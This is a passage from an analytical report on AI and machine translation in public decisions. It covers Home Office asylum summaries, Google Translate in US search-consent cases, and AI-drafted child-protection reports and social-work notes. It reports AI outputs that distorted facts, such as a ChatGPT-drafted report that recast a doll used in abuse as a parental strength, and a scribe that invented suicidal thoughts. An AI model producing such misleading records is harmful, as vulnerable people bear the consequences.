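Here $\hat p$ is the observed rate of 45/203, *n* is 203, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval is roughly 17% to 28%. For the 30 failures at second review, it is 11% to 20%. Open Rights Group called both rates "significantly higher" than the pilot's 9%, according to the Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*. The first rate clearly is, but the second is only a little higher after allowing for the margin of error, and the checkers in the pilot used different criteria.

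It is unclear how the Home Office chose the 203 summaries. If its specialists focused on summaries that caseworkers had complained about, the 22% failure rate would be too high. This probably can't explain much of the figure, because the inbox for reporting bad summaries received only seven reports in four months. If all seven were in the sample and failed, the failure rate among the other 196 would still be 19%.

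The 19 summaries that neither passed nor failed are also unexplained. Counting them all as failures would raise the first rate to 32%. Checkers may have flagged some of them for a second opinion without failing them. Second review covered 56 summaries, so if it included all 45 failures, the other 11 could have come from these 19.

If so, the specialists often disagreed. Only 30 summaries failed at the second stage, so at least 15 of the original 45 failures must have passed it. Illingworth describes the 30 as having failed "again", but up to 11 of them may have failed for the first time. The 15% figure is the more cautious one, although a more lenient second reviewer isn't necessarily more accurate.

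The Home Office has not disclosed how many summaries it produced in these months. Open Rights Group and Illingworth estimate about 70,000 cases, based on an average of 17,515 a month. On that estimate, the specialists checked about 0.3% of the summaries. A failure rate of 22% would mean about 15,500 bad summaries, with a range of 12,000 to 20,000, and a rate of 15% would mean about 10,300.

The estimate of 70,000 looks high, because it would mean the Home Office summarised more different interviews in four months than there were cases in the whole queue. Tuckett reports that about 58,500 cases were waiting for an initial decision in October 2025, and fewer than 50,000 the following month. The monthly average may count the same case more than once. If the true number were 30,000, the two failure rates would mean about 6,700 and 4,400 bad summaries.

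However many summaries there are, checking 0.3% of them can give a reasonable estimate of the failure rate if they are chosen at random. But it does very little to protect claimants, because almost every bad summary stays in use.

A bad summary doesn't necessarily lead to a wrong decision, because the caseworker may notice the fault while reading the transcript, or the fault may not affect the claim. Nobody has published an estimate of how often a bad summary changes the outcome. If, purely for illustration, one in a hundred did, 10,300 bad summaries would produce about 100 wrong decisions. Some of those could be grants of asylum to people who did not qualify.

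### How a summary can pass with important facts missing

Illingworth also reports that a summary cannot fail solely because it leaves out important facts. The specialists use a form with five criteria, including relevance, which covers whether the summary has left out the most important facts from the interview. In September 2026, the Home Office explained that a summary fails if specialists judge it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or give it a consistency score of 2 or below, but did not list a low relevance score as a reason for failure.

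The Home Office's wording supports Illingworth's reading, although a specialist who noticed a terrible omission could fail the summary as useless for orientation. But that is left to the specialist's discretion, and a summary can be good for orientation while missing something that decides the claim.

Suppose a woman tells her interviewer that police arrested her at a protest, and that after she left the country, officers went to her mother's house and asked where she was. A summary that described only the arrest would be consistent with the transcript, and the caseworker could tell from it what sort of claim she was making. But refugee status depends on whether she has a well-founded fear of persecution if she returns, and the visit to her mother's house is better evidence than the arrest that the police are still looking for her. The specialist could give this summary a low score for relevance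 and still pass it.

The failure rates after the rollout may therefore understate omissions. In the pilot, missing information was a stated reason for removing a summary. The later rule is narrower on missing information, yet more summaries failed. The Home Office already has the relevance scores for the 203 summaries, and publishing them would show how many had serious gaps.

### Where the 23 minutes come from

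The Home Office's main defence is that caseworkers make the decisions. In October 2026, a spokesperson told the magazine WIRED that the tools only help staff navigate interview records and policy information, and "cannot be used in isolation and do not make decisions on claims" (Bot Mutiny, *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports*, 2026). Norris told Parliament in April that caseworkers must read all the evidence before they decide.

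If caseworkers follow this rule, a bad summary should do limited harm, because they also read the transcript. But the 23 minutes that the tool saved in the pilot were time caseworkers would otherwise have spent reviewing the transcript. Illingworth concludes that the tool saves time only to the extent that caseworkers read the summary instead of the transcript.

Part of the time saving could be harmless. People read a long document faster when they already know what it is about, and some caseworkers in the pilot described the summary as a refresher on the basis of the claim. A caseworker who has already read the transcript carefully may reasonably use the summary to avoid rereading all of it. The rest of the saving could come from caseworkers skimming or skipping pages they would otherwise have read. The Home Office measured only the total time, so the pilot doesn't show how much each of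 these contributed.

The lack of source references makes the harmless explanation somewhat less convincing. The spokesperson described the tool as a way to navigate the record, but a summary is not much help with that unless it has page numbers to take the caseworker straight to the right passage.

Alsherif and Deen (2026), in *AI in Asylum Decisions*, a briefing for members of Parliament, point out that caseworkers have no duty to verify the AI's output against the original. A caseworker could read every page of the transcript, as the rule requires, without checking whether the summary matches it.

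The Home Office cannot easily tell whether its caseworkers follow the rule that they read the interview transcript. Norris pointed to a quality check on whether the caseworker considered all the documents submitted in support of a claim. The assessor has to judge this from the case file, which contains the decision but no record of how closely anyone read the transcript. In its evaluation, the Home Office wrote that caseworkers could not base a decision on the tool alone, but it described nothing that would stop them from relying on the summary.

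Caseworkers are under strong pressure to work quickly. In a survey for Tuckett's inspection, 84% of the caseworkers who responded believed that senior managers put quantity before quality. The Home Office raised its productivity targets in July 2025, when none of the main units was meeting its quality targets. Staff turnover was 42% a year, and people typically left after about 11 months. Many of those reading the summaries therefore have little experience of what a good one should contain.

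The best argument for the tool comes from the same inspection. Before the summaries went into general use, inspectors found that caseworkers were recording and assessing relevant facts poorly. In one internal check in 2025, 37 of 47 decisions to grant asylum lacked enough evidence to support them. A tired caseworker with a 50-page transcript will miss things too, and a summary might draw attention to some of them. The Home Office has not published a test of this. It would need to compare caseworkers who had unscreened summaries with caseworkers who had none, and check both sets of decisions against the transcripts.

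There is also little sign yet that the tool has sped up the system as a whole. According to the Electronic Immigration Network, Open Rights Group calculated that average monthly initial decisions since April 2026 were about 42% lower than in the same period of 2025, and that the average wait between interview and decision was 29% longer. Many other things affect these figures, including staff numbers and the size of the queue, so they don't show that the tool slowed anything down. But they make it hard to argue that the time saved in the pilot has led to quicker decisions.

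### What claimants can see

The claimant is best placed to notice an omission because she knows what she said in the interview. She may correct the interview record but cannot see or correct the summary. Anna Turley, who succeeded Norris as minister, wrote in August 2026 that asylum seekers "are not specifically told AI has been used" in considering their claims.

If a claimant corrects her transcript after the software has summarised it, the correction only partly helps her unless someone also produces a new summary. If she is refused, she may discover a mistake because the refusal letter repeats it. She would notice a false statement that she belonged to a political party, for example. An omission is harder to recognise because the letter wouldn't mention the missing fact, and she might assume that the caseworker had read about it and thought it unimportant.

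Asylum claimants in the UK have less chance of finding an AI error than the Afghan woman whose "I" became "we". Her translator could find the error because the case file contained both the English statement and the Pashto. A lawyer in the UK can compare the refusal letter with the interview transcript, but not with the summary that may have influenced the refusal.

The Home Office has refused to publish the prompt, the instructions that tell the model what to include in a summary. The wording matters because a prompt for the "main" events might produce quite different omissions from a prompt for every date and threat. In ICO's *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026), the Information Commissioner, who rules on freedom of information disputes, decided that the department could withhold details of how it evaluated its asylum AI pilots. The law protects information about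 developing policy and information supplied in confidence.

Neither asylum tool appears on the government's public register of algorithms. Illingworth notes that other public bodies, including the schools inspectorate and the services that run courts and prosecutions, have listed their summarising software. The Home Office replied that it began developing its tools before registration became mandatory and is completing the records retrospectively. It has no plans for an independent audit because, it says, the tools are still in "early deployment and iteration", although one is already available to all caseworkers.

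### The legal opinion

In March 2026, before the rollout, Open Rights Group published *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government*, a joint legal opinion it had commissioned on the two tools. The opinion's central point is that both tools write new text for the caseworker to consider, rather than sorting or indexing the evidence. Caseworkers must by law consider all the material facts, and a summary may "filter out" some of them before the decision.

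The opinion also criticises the pilot's 9% figure because the Home Office did not explain how it measured accuracy or what standard it was aiming for. Nobody outside the department can tell whether the model invented facts or summarised real ones badly. The evidence for the policy search tool was even weaker. The Home Office asked users how confident they were in its answers, but the opinion found no sign that anyone had measured how often the answers were wrong.

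On this basis, the opinion concludes that the Home Office is failing to follow important parts of the *AI Playbook for the UK Government*, or that there are serious concerns that it is. Under this official guidance, departments should, among other things, keep meaningful human control and test their systems properly. According to Alsherif and Deen, the Home Office later confirmed that it had not followed the playbook's principles, and referred to the pilots in its explanation. The pilots took place before the government published the playbook in February 2025, but the rollout to all caseworkers came more than a year later.

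Britain has no general AI statute, and the EU AI Act, with its exemption for preparatory tasks, does not bind the Home Office. A legal challenge would therefore have to rely on older law. The opinion considers possible grounds including data protection, the duty on public bodies to consider equality, general public law, and the ban on inhuman treatment in Article 3 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The data protection argument is the easiest to connect to the summaries. An interview summary consists of personal data, and the Home Office may be breaking the law if it does not let people correct mistakes in it.

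According to Open Rights Group, the opinion concludes that the Home Office's approach is "likely to be unlawful". The Electronic Immigration Network reports, more cautiously, that the use of the tools may breach legal obligations. An opinion commissioned by a campaign group has no legal force, and a court might well accept the Home Office's answer that a trained person reads the evidence and decides. But to bring a case, a claimant would normally need to know that the software had summarised her interview, which the Home Office doesn't tell her.

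### No wrongful refusal traced to a summary so far

None of the investigations and news reports up to late October 2026 identifies anyone whom the Home Office wrongly refused asylum because of a faulty summary. This is weak evidence that the tool is safe, because it had been in general use for only six months, appeals take time, and neither claimants nor their lawyers can see the summaries.

The closest known case concerns country information. The Home Office refused asylum to a Moroccan woman who said she had escaped a forced child marriage and years of abuse, and who feared that her husband would kill her. The refusal letter cited a Home Office policy note from July 2021 as evidence that Morocco could protect her. A judge in the Upper Tribunal, which hears immigration appeals, found that the note appeared never to have existed. The judge thought the references bore the "hallmarks" of AI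 and said that, if AI had invented them, it was "an extremely serious failing". The Law Platform, a legal news site, reported the judge's findings in July 2026, based on a story in The Guardian.

The Home Office later produced an unpublished internal note on Morocco, which did not conclude that the country was generally safe for women in her position. A Home Office spokesperson did not directly address the suggestion that someone had used AI. The appeal was still continuing at the time of the report, which does not show what software the caseworker used, if any. The case doesn't implicate the summarisation tool, which works from interviews. The judge caught this error by looking for the document that the letter cited, but a fact missing from a summary would leave no citation to check.

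The borders inspectorate may be able to check the summaries in a new inspection by comparing each one with its transcript and the decision that followed. According to Bot Mutiny, the inspectorate has asked Open Rights Group for more information about the tools while it decides what to inspect next year, but it would not confirm which topics it is considering. Its last inspection of asylum casework, for which Tuckett's staff reviewed 102 case files, ended in December 2025, too early to cover the summaries in general use. Tuckett said at the time that the use of AI in asylum work was in its infancy. The Home Office has promised to publish updated evaluations of both tools.

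## Police searches agreed to through Google Translate

American police officers sometimes use a translation app to ask a driver for permission to search a car. If they find drugs, the driver's lawyer can ask a judge to exclude the evidence, and the judge may then have to examine how the app translated that one question. The Home Office's asylum summaries get no such scrutiny, because neither claimants nor their lawyers can see them.

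### The traffic stop in Kansas

At about 3 a.m. on September 21, 2017, Trooper Ryan Wolting of the Kansas Highway Patrol stopped a car with a suspended registration on Interstate 70. The driver, Omar Cruz-Zamora, asked whether Wolting spoke Spanish. Wolting didn't, so he had Cruz-Zamora sit in the patrol car and opened Google Translate on the laptop there. As Judge Carlos Murguia (2018) describes in *United States v. Cruz-Zamora*, Wolting typed questions in English, and Cruz-Zamora read the Spanish translation on the screen and answered in Spanish or a little English.

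In this way Wolting learned that Cruz-Zamora was going to Kansas City to see an uncle and the car belonged to his girlfriend. He gave Cruz-Zamora a warning about the registration and said "Adios", but then asked more questions. Cruz-Zamora said he had $7,700 in cash in the car. Wolting typed either "Can I search the car" or "Can I search your car", and pointed two fingers at his own eyes and then at the car. By Wolting's account, Cruz-Zamora answered "yeah, yeah go" and told him not to steal the money. Wolting found about 14 pounds of methamphetamine and cocaine.

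Google Translate turned "Can I search the car" into "¿Puedo buscar el auto?" *Buscar* normally means to search for something, not to search inside it. Sara Gardner, a professional interpreter who testified about the app, showed the problem by translating the Spanish back into English, which gave "Can I find the car." Wolting could have done this check, called back-translation, on his laptop in a few seconds.

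He relied instead on whether the answers seemed "appropriate". That is a fair test for a question like "Where are you going?", because someone who misread it would be unlikely to reply with a destination. But "yes" is an appropriate answer to almost any question that begins with "Can I", so it is weak evidence that someone understood a request to search.

### What counts as consent

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches. Courts treat a search without a warrant as unreasonable unless an exception applies, such as the person's consent. The prosecution has to prove consent. In the federal courts that cover Kansas, it must show that the consent was "unequivocal and specific and freely and intelligently given", and that the officer used no duress or coercion. The judge considers all the circumstances, including any language barrier. Simply giving way to an officer's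 authority is not consent.

A bad translation can therefore undermine consent even if the driver can tell what the officer is about to do, because he may not realise that the officer is asking a question and that he could say no. Cruz-Zamora's remark about his money suggests that he expected Wolting to go into the car. But he testified that he didn't understand that Wolting was asking permission and didn't believe he could stop the search.

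The in-car camera recorded the conversation but not the laptop screen, so Johana Garcia, the interpreter who prepared the transcript, could only note the sound of typing in place of Wolting's questions. Shortly before the supposed consent, Cruz-Zamora said something about looking for an item in front of the car. Wolting asked whether he understood, and he said no. After more typing he said, "Ah, okay. Yeah...yeah. Go. Yes," but nobody could establish what he was agreeing to.

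Gardner counted nine times during the stop when Cruz-Zamora said he did not understand. At one point he seemed to read a question back as "Do you have a driver for the license?" Garcia testified that "¿Puedo buscar el auto?" was not quite how a Spanish speaker would ask to search a car, so he would have had to guess. Murguia held that the government had not proved consent.

The opinion is weakest on the gesture. The judge mentions that Wolting pointed to his eyes and the car, but does not weigh this when explaining why consent failed, and does not discuss the remark about the money. Together, the gesture and the remark are decent evidence that Cruz-Zamora knew a search was coming, but much weaker evidence that he thought he had a choice, because an officer could point at a car while giving an order just as easily as while asking a question.

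### Why the judge did not excuse the officer

Courts can exclude evidence from an unlawful search in order to deter police misconduct. They make an exception when an officer acted in good faith, usually because he reasonably relied on someone else's mistake. The government argued that the mistake here was Google's. It also pointed out that an officer who speaks no Spanish can never tell whether a translation from an app or a live interpreter is accurate.

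Murguia accepted that an officer might reasonably use Google Translate to ask for a name or a destination. But he held that relying on it to obtain consent to an otherwise illegal search was unreasonable, especially when the officer had better options. Wolting admitted that a live interpreter would be more reliable, but testified that he did not know one was available to him and that his department had no policy against using the app. Much of the fault may therefore have been the department's. Excluding the evidence still gives a department a reason to write a policy and tell its troopers how to reach an interpreter.

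The government's comparison of Google Translate with live interpreters is only partly right. An officer who doesn't speak Spanish can't check the translation in either case, but an interpreter can ask what the officer means by "search", notice that the driver looks puzzled, and later testify about the words she used.

The Volokh Conspiracy's *"Google Translate" and the Law of Consent Searches*, a post on a blog written mostly by law professors, supports the ruling by contrasting it with *Herring v. United States*, in which the Supreme Court excused police who had relied on a wrong entry in a database of arrest warrants. Police build such databases for that use, and the entries are usually accurate. But the post argues that everyone knew Google Translate gave only a rough idea of what someone had said. An officer today could make a better case for relying on an app, because machine translation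 has improved greatly since 2018. He would still need to explain why he did not call an interpreter if one was available.

### The word "registrar"

In February 2020, Corporal Mark Conrad of the Pennsylvania State Police stopped Brenda Ramirez-Mendoza for speeding on Interstate 80. He spoke into Google Translate on his phone, which displayed the Spanish and read it aloud, and she replied the same way. In *United States v. Ramirez-Mendoza*, Chief Judge Matthew Brann (2021) quotes some of the results. When she said that her boyfriend drove a truck, the app produced "My boyfriend is a trailer". An answer about his route became "Because the one in New York goes Kentucky from fifth and leaves Texas." Conrad could at least see from these that the app was translating badly. But when he asked whether police had stopped her since she left California, the Spanish translation asked whether she would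 "go by" the police, and he had no way to notice the error.

Conrad finally said that he "would like to search the car to make sure, okay?" The app used the verb *registrar*. Ramirez-Mendoza said "uh-huh" and nodded, and Conrad found a large package of fentanyl. She testified that she thought he meant some kind of check and did not realise he wanted to look inside the car or go through her belongings.

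The prosecution had a transcript by an FBI linguist but did not call her as a witness, and Conrad could not vouch for the Spanish. Brann therefore refused to rely on the translated parts. Without them, the government had no evidence that *registrar* meant "to search", so he held that it had not proved consent.

The app had probably chosen a correct word. In an earlier case against Pavel Leiva, which Brann cites on another point, defence experts gave "¿Puedo registrar su carro?" as a correct way to ask to search a car. The prosecution could have shown this by calling one witness.

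According to the linguist's version, the Spanish meant "I like to search the car", followed by "to make sure that it is all right". Conrad's "okay?", the only part of his sentence that asked for an answer, had also become part of the reason for the search. Brann wrote that the government would lose even if he accepted this translation, because a statement is much more coercive than a request. He called the app a useful tool with "an alarming capacity for miscommunication and error", and said that it need only fail once to defeat consent.

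Conrad also had alternatives. His department used written consent forms, but he did not look for one, and he had a trained drug dog in his car throughout the stop.

### Similar words, different results

In Texas, a judge upheld a search after a trooper asked for consent in almost the same Spanish as in the Kansas case. *Google Translate Might Not Always be the Best Way* (Grosdidier, 2019), a Texas Bar Journal article, describes the case, *United States v. Salas Antuna*. The trooper first asked in English, "Can I look? Can I search?", and pointed to his eyes and then to the trunk. Salas Antuna opened the trunk, which contained nothing illegal. The trooper then looked up a Spanish question on Google Translate and asked twice, "¿Puedo buscar?", pointing again to his eyes. Salas Antuna said "sí" both times, and the trooper found methamphetamine.

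The court translated the phrase as "May I look for?", but held that any words are enough if a reasonable person would understand from them, in context, that the officer wants permission to examine the vehicle. It also accepted that the trooper had relied on the app in good faith. Murguia thought the important difference was that Salas Antuna had shown he understood what the trooper wanted by opening his trunk in response to an English question, while Cruz-Zamora had done nothing comparable.

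In the appeals court's account in *USA v. Pavel Leiva*, given by Judge William Bauer (2016), Illinois trooper Dustin Weiss used an app called iTranslate to tell Leiva that he was free to go, but asked to search his car without it. Weiss said, "Puedo buscar su coche?" Leiva answered "Yes", nodded and said "Sí". Weiss repeated "Sí?" and Leiva again said "Sí". The search produced 65 fraudulent credit cards.

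Three experts testified that Weiss had asked whether he could look for, get or locate the car. One thought that adding the word *en*, as in "buscar en su coche", might have conveyed a search inside it. The courts agreed that the Spanish was wrong but upheld the search. Leiva's car stood 20 to 25 feet away and had not moved since the stop, so Weiss had no reason to ask for help finding it. Leiva answered at once and showed no sign of finding the question strange.

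Cruz-Zamora's car was just as easy to see, so the same reasoning could have counted against him. The main differences were his repeated confusion and the missing record of what Wolting had typed.

In Nebraska, the translation problem was about which bag the suspect had agreed to let the officer search. In May 2017 an investigator, Kevin Finn, approached Adan Garcia-Garcia in an Omaha bus station and asked through a phone app to search his "bolsa". Garcia-Garcia said yes. He had a checked suitcase beside the bus and a small cloth bag on board. A Spanish expert testified that *bolsa* can be a general word for a bag but would not usually refer to luggage. Garcia-Garcia led Finn outside and gestured towards the passenger part of the bus. Finn pointed to the suitcase, asked "¿permite?" ("may I?"), and then found heroin in it.

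In *United States v. Adan Garcia-Garcia* (2020), the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Nebraska and neighbouring states, upheld the search 2–1 in an opinion by Judge Raymond Gruender. The court asks whether the officer reasonably believed that the suspect had consented, whatever the suspect thought. Translation errors therefore matter much less, because an officer can reasonably believe a wrong translation as long as the conversation seems to be going well. Garcia-Garcia had given suitable answers to five questions through the app.

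Judge Kelly, who dissented, thought Finn should have realised that he and Garcia-Garcia were talking about different bags. After the arrest, Garcia-Garcia said in English that he could not understand the app, and Finn stopped using it and decided to get an interpreter. The judges also disagreed about what the video showed. According to the majority, Garcia-Garcia raised his hands and nodded when Finn asked "¿permite?", but Kelly saw him raise his hands, step back and quickly shake his head.

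In July 2025 the Sixth Circuit, another federal appeals court, also ruled for the government in a case about a Kentucky stop. Trooper Ethan Whitlock had typed his questions into Google Translate. Javier Ceja-Torres read them in Spanish, answered in English, and nodded when Whitlock asked to search. Judge Richard Griffin (2025) held in *United States v. Javier Alejandro Ceja-Torres* that the trial court could reasonably find consent because Ceja-Torres had shown no confusion during a long conversation.

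Ceja-Torres's lawyers submitted screenshots in which Google had translated "search" as the Spanish for "register". The word was presumably *registrar*, which can mean either. If so, the verb that the Kentucky defence lawyers presented as a mistranslation was the one Leiva's experts had recommended. Griffin dismissed the screenshots as speculation because nothing showed that Whitlock's own question had been mistranslated.

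| Defendant | How the officer asked | Signs of understanding | Evidence about the Spanish | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leiva (Illinois, 2016) | Aloud in Spanish, without the app | Immediate "yes", a nod, "sí" twice | Three experts said it meant "look for", "get" or "locate" | Search upheld |
| Salas Antuna (Texas, 2017) | English and a gesture, then Spanish from the app | Opened the trunk, later said "sí" twice | Court accepted that it was imprecise | Search upheld |
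| Cruz-Zamora (Kansas, 2018) | Typed into the app, with a gesture | "Yeah. Go", after saying he did not understand | No record of the typed question; two interpreters criticised the likely wording | Consent not proved, evidence excluded |
| Garcia-Garcia (Nebraska, 2020) | App, then pointing and "¿permite?" | Suitable answers to five questions | Expert disputed the use of *bolsa* | Search upheld, 2–1 |
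| Ramirez-Mendoza (Pennsylvania, 2021) | Spoken into the app, no gesture | "Uh-huh" and a nod | Linguist did not testify | Consent not proved, search upheld on other grounds |
| Ceja-Torres (Kentucky, 2025) | Typed into the app | Answered in English, nodded | No evidence of a mistranslation | Search upheld |

Judges gave more weight to what the suspect did, how the earlier conversation had gone, and whether he could speak some English than to the accuracy of the Spanish. The prosecution won in Illinois even though the phrase was wrong, and failed to prove consent in Pennsylvania even though the verb was probably correct.

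They also differed over which side is disadvantaged when nobody can prove what the app produced. In Pennsylvania, Brann held the lack of proof against the government and would not assume that the app was accurate just because it usually works. In Kentucky, the absence of any evidence of a mistranslation counted against the defendant. The prosecution formally had to prove consent in both cases. But Brann decided the facts himself, while the Sixth Circuit asked only whether a trial court had clearly gone wrong, and had to view the evidence in the light most favourable to the government.

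This deference can help a defendant too. In *State v. Arce* (2025), an Ohio appeals court upheld a decision to exclude cocaine and $18,000 in cash, in an opinion by Judge Thomas Osowik. Jeffrey Arce had repeatedly held out his phone so that the person on the line could translate. Detective Sergeant Moore refused and asked in English, "You're good if we look?" When Arce said "Excuse me?", she told him, "I said you're okay with us looking in the vehicle". He shrugged and said "No problem." Moore later got an interpreter to explain Arce's right to silence because he could not understand it in English. One judge agreed with the result but called the case close, saying the evidence could also have supported a finding of consent.

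A translation app did not cause the problem in Ohio and might have helped, because a machine translation of the question would probably have been clearer to Arce than Moore's English.

### How the errors came to light

These translations received close attention because the defendants faced prison. Ceja-Torres got nine years and Garcia-Garcia nearly four. A defence lawyer has good reason to check the video line by line, and can call an interpreter to explain what the Spanish meant. The prosecution has to prove consent, whereas the Afghan asylum seeker whose "I" became "we" had to persuade a judge that she was telling the truth.

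Recordings made the close reading possible, but they had gaps. The camera in Conrad's case picked up the Spanish because his phone read it aloud. Wolting typed his questions, so the recording did not capture the most important sentence of the stop. Finn could not remember exactly what he had asked through his app. A saved copy of each question and its translation would have settled much of the argument in Kansas and Nebraska, though it would not have shown whether Garcia-Garcia nodded.

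Leiva's trial shows that human interpreters also make mistakes, and how a court can handle them. His afternoon interpreter, who was from Guatemala, had trouble with his Cuban Spanish and said so when she could not follow him. His lawyers complained that she was paraphrasing, and he raised his hand when he did not understand a question. The judge told everyone to keep it short and made sure there was a recording to check later. Bauer and his colleagues found that the trial was still fair, but they thought it a closer question whether the judge should have replaced the interpreter. At the roadside, the app gives no sign when it is unsure, and the driver has no lawyer there to object.

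Courts see only a few of the searches that people agree to without understanding the request. A driver who misunderstands the question, says "yes" and has nothing illegal in the car will usually drive away without being charged. He has no evidence to exclude, so no interpreter reviews the video. The police eventually found evidence of a crime in every case described here, so these cases are a poor guide to how often such misunderstandings happen.

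### The harm on each side

Wolting searched Cruz-Zamora's car without valid permission, which is the harm the Fourth Amendment exists to prevent. The prosecution lost 14 pounds of hard drugs as evidence, and without them it would have had great difficulty proving possession with intent to distribute. That loss is also a harm, because the public has an interest in convicting drug traffickers. Both harms came from the same badly translated question, and excluding the evidence will not make translation more accurate at the next stop unless police departments change their practice.

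In the Pennsylvania case, the prosecution could still use the fentanyl as evidence. Police may search a car without consent if they have probable cause, meaning a fair probability of finding contraband or evidence of a crime. Brann found that Conrad had probable cause because Ramirez-Mendoza had shown him false identification and there were other signs of trafficking, including a strong smell of air freshener and a car registered to someone else. In Leiva's case, the credit cards would probably have been inadmissible without consent, because Weiss's only other grounds for a search were a traffic violation and a nervous driver.

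Police can cheaply avoid most of this risk by having the driver read and sign an accurately translated consent form, which Brann calls the apparent "gold standard" when no interpreter is available. Finn had a Spanish form available in Omaha but used the app anyway. A form also needs a competent translator, and Brann cites a Tennessee case in which a court found no consent because mistakes had made the form nonsensical. But a department can have one form checked properly and use it at every stop, whereas an app produces a new translation each time an officer asks for consent.

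## AI-written reports in child protection and policing

Social workers and police officers write reports of what they see and hear, and a court may later rely on those reports. Some of them now have AI write the first draft from their notes or a recording. In most of the search cases, lawyers could check a video to find out what the officer and driver had said. A report drafted from notes is harder to check, because the only other record of a home visit may be the social worker's memory.

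### The doll in the Children's Court report

The best-documented case comes from the Australian state of Victoria, where a child protection worker used ChatGPT in about September 2023 to draft a court report on a young child. The child's parents faced charges over sexual offences, though not offences against the child. The main account is *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker* (2024), by the Office of the Victorian Information Commissioner (OVIC), the state's privacy regulator.

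A worker writes this kind of report to assess the risks to a child and the parents' ability to keep the child safe. The Children's Court uses it to decide whether the child needs protection and what order to make. In this case, an early passage recorded that the father had used one of the child's dolls for sexual purposes. A later passage described the same doll as a notable strength, because the parents had provided "age-appropriate toys" that helped the child develop.

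The report therefore included the doll but reversed what it meant. The Department of Families, Fairness and Housing, which runs child protection in Victoria, found similar softening in the surrounding text. It described violent and deviant sexual behaviour as "alleged misconduct" and credited the adults with showing care and support as parents. "Alleged" is fair if no court has convicted the person, but "misconduct" could mean almost anything. Anyone who trusted these passages would have thought the child safer at home than the facts suggested. The department acknowledged that this could have led it to do too little to stop the harm.

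The worker admitted using ChatGPT, and said it saved time and made the work look more professional, for example by turning dot points into full paragraphs. Such rewording can change the substance of a risk assessment, which consists largely of judgements about what facts mean. A model that expands a dot point about toys into a paragraph has to give some reason why the toys matter. These reports also cover family strengths, which may have encouraged ChatGPT to write praise. This is only a guess, because nobody else has seen what the worker typed. The department's logs record who opened the ChatGPT website but not what they entered or what came back, and the worker's resignation limited the department's inquiries.

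OVIC thought the passage about the doll was too inappropriate for any human practitioner to have reasonably written. Together with the worker's admission, this is strong evidence that ChatGPT generated it. It is not quite proof, because the department also found poor risk assessments elsewhere in the worker's unit, and its reviewers often could not tell whether a bad passage came from ChatGPT or from bad practice.

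### How a lawyer noticed

The worker claimed to check and edit ChatGPT's text. The team manager reviewed the report and signed it off, and it went to the court. About a week later, on the day of another hearing, one of the department's lawyers read it and found the language odd and the risk assessment inadequate. The lawyer suspected that ChatGPT had been used and raised concerns. The department withdrew the report, submitted a new one, and informed the people affected and OVIC.

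An attentive reader could have spotted this mistake without the case file, because the report contained both descriptions of the doll and they contradicted each other, but the worker and the manager had let it through. If the draft had also omitted the first description, the second would have looked like an ordinary remark about toys, and only someone who knew the case could have identified the mistake.

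The report's style also gave the lawyer reason to be suspicious. It contained American spelling, overcomplicated sentences and some nonsensical ones. Current models make fewer such slips, and they will write in Australian English if asked. The lawyer would have had less reason to suspect a report that contained the same misjudgement but was written in the department's usual plain style.

OVIC found that the report had not changed any decision by child protection staff or the court. The court had removed the child from the parents' care under interim orders before the worker wrote the report. The known harm was to privacy. OVIC concluded that the worker had probably entered names and other personal details into ChatGPT, although the worker denied it. When the mother, father and carer heard that OpenAI had received their information, they variously described feeling anxious and overwhelmed.

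### How widely staff used ChatGPT

The department reviewed 796 cases that the worker's unit had handled over a year. It found signs of ChatGPT in 100 of them, or about 13%. The affected documents included court reports, case notes and risk assessments. The true number could be higher or lower. Reviewers looked for clues such as gushing praise and American phrasing, so they could have wrongly flagged a worker's own flowery writing and missed well-edited AI text. They sometimes disagreed about the same document.

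The department said none of the other documents could have distorted the risk to a child as badly as the first. OVIC agreed, but it had seen only nine examples, which the department supplied.

One of the published examples errs in the opposite direction, describing in the style of a novel a family home with empty pizza boxes, stained carpets and mildew creeping up the bathroom walls. OVIC lists the passage as an unusual description and does not say whether any of it was false. But a judge would naturally assume that a worker had seen the mildew. If ChatGPT had added such details, they would have counted against the parents.

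Nearly 900 of the department's about 7,000 employees opened the ChatGPT website between July and December 2023, though many may never have used it for casework. When the department's chief information officer emailed them to ask for examples of safe and constructive use, only ten replied. They mentioned translation as one of the uses.

### What the regulator ordered

OVIC found that the department had seriously breached two privacy principles, which require reasonable steps to keep personal information accurate and secure. When the worker wrote the report, the department had no specific rules on tools like ChatGPT. It had covered the tools' risks in sessions for managers and leaders, who were supposed to pass the information on.

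OVIC concluded that guidance alone could not control the risk in child protection. In September 2024 it ordered the department to tell child protection staff not to use such tools in their official duties, and to block 15 named tools, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grammarly. The department also had to keep looking for similar tools to block, stop these staff from using Microsoft 365 Copilot, and report to OVIC on how well the measures were working. The blocks had to stay in place until 5 November 2026, unless the department could show that better models or better controls had made them unnecessary.

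The department accepted that it had breached both principles, but called the case an isolated incident and said that OVIC had found no staff using generative AI for sensitive work. OVIC replied that it had found staff doing so. The use of ChatGPT is hard to call isolated when one unit had 100 suspected cases, though reviewers found only one distortion this serious.

### AI transcription in British social work

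British councils have been much keener on AI for this work. Social workers use transcription tools called AI scribes to produce case notes and other official documents. Parker (2026) reports in *Scribe and prejudice?* that 85 local authorities were using one such tool in 2025.

Imogen Parker is an associate director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches how AI affects society. The institute published a study of these tools in February 2026, based on 39 interviews. Oliver Bruff, a researcher at the institute, said in CELCIS's webinar on children's care, *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*, that most of the interviews were with social workers who had used the tools, and the rest were with senior managers and experts from industry and academia. CASCAIDr (2026), which gives legal advice on social care, adds that the interviews ran from spring to autumn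 2025 and covered 17 local authorities in England and Scotland. A study this small can identify kinds of error but cannot measure how common they are.

One tool recorded that a client had suicidal thoughts, although the client had "at no point" mentioned them. The social worker deleted the claim before it reached the official file, but other errors did reach files. In Professional Social Work Magazine's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies*, an interviewee describes children's files that contained wrong names or a record of someone talking about a cat. Bruff gave an example in which the tool wrote about the weather or a pet when the social worker needed a record of parents' intense arguments that were distressing their child.

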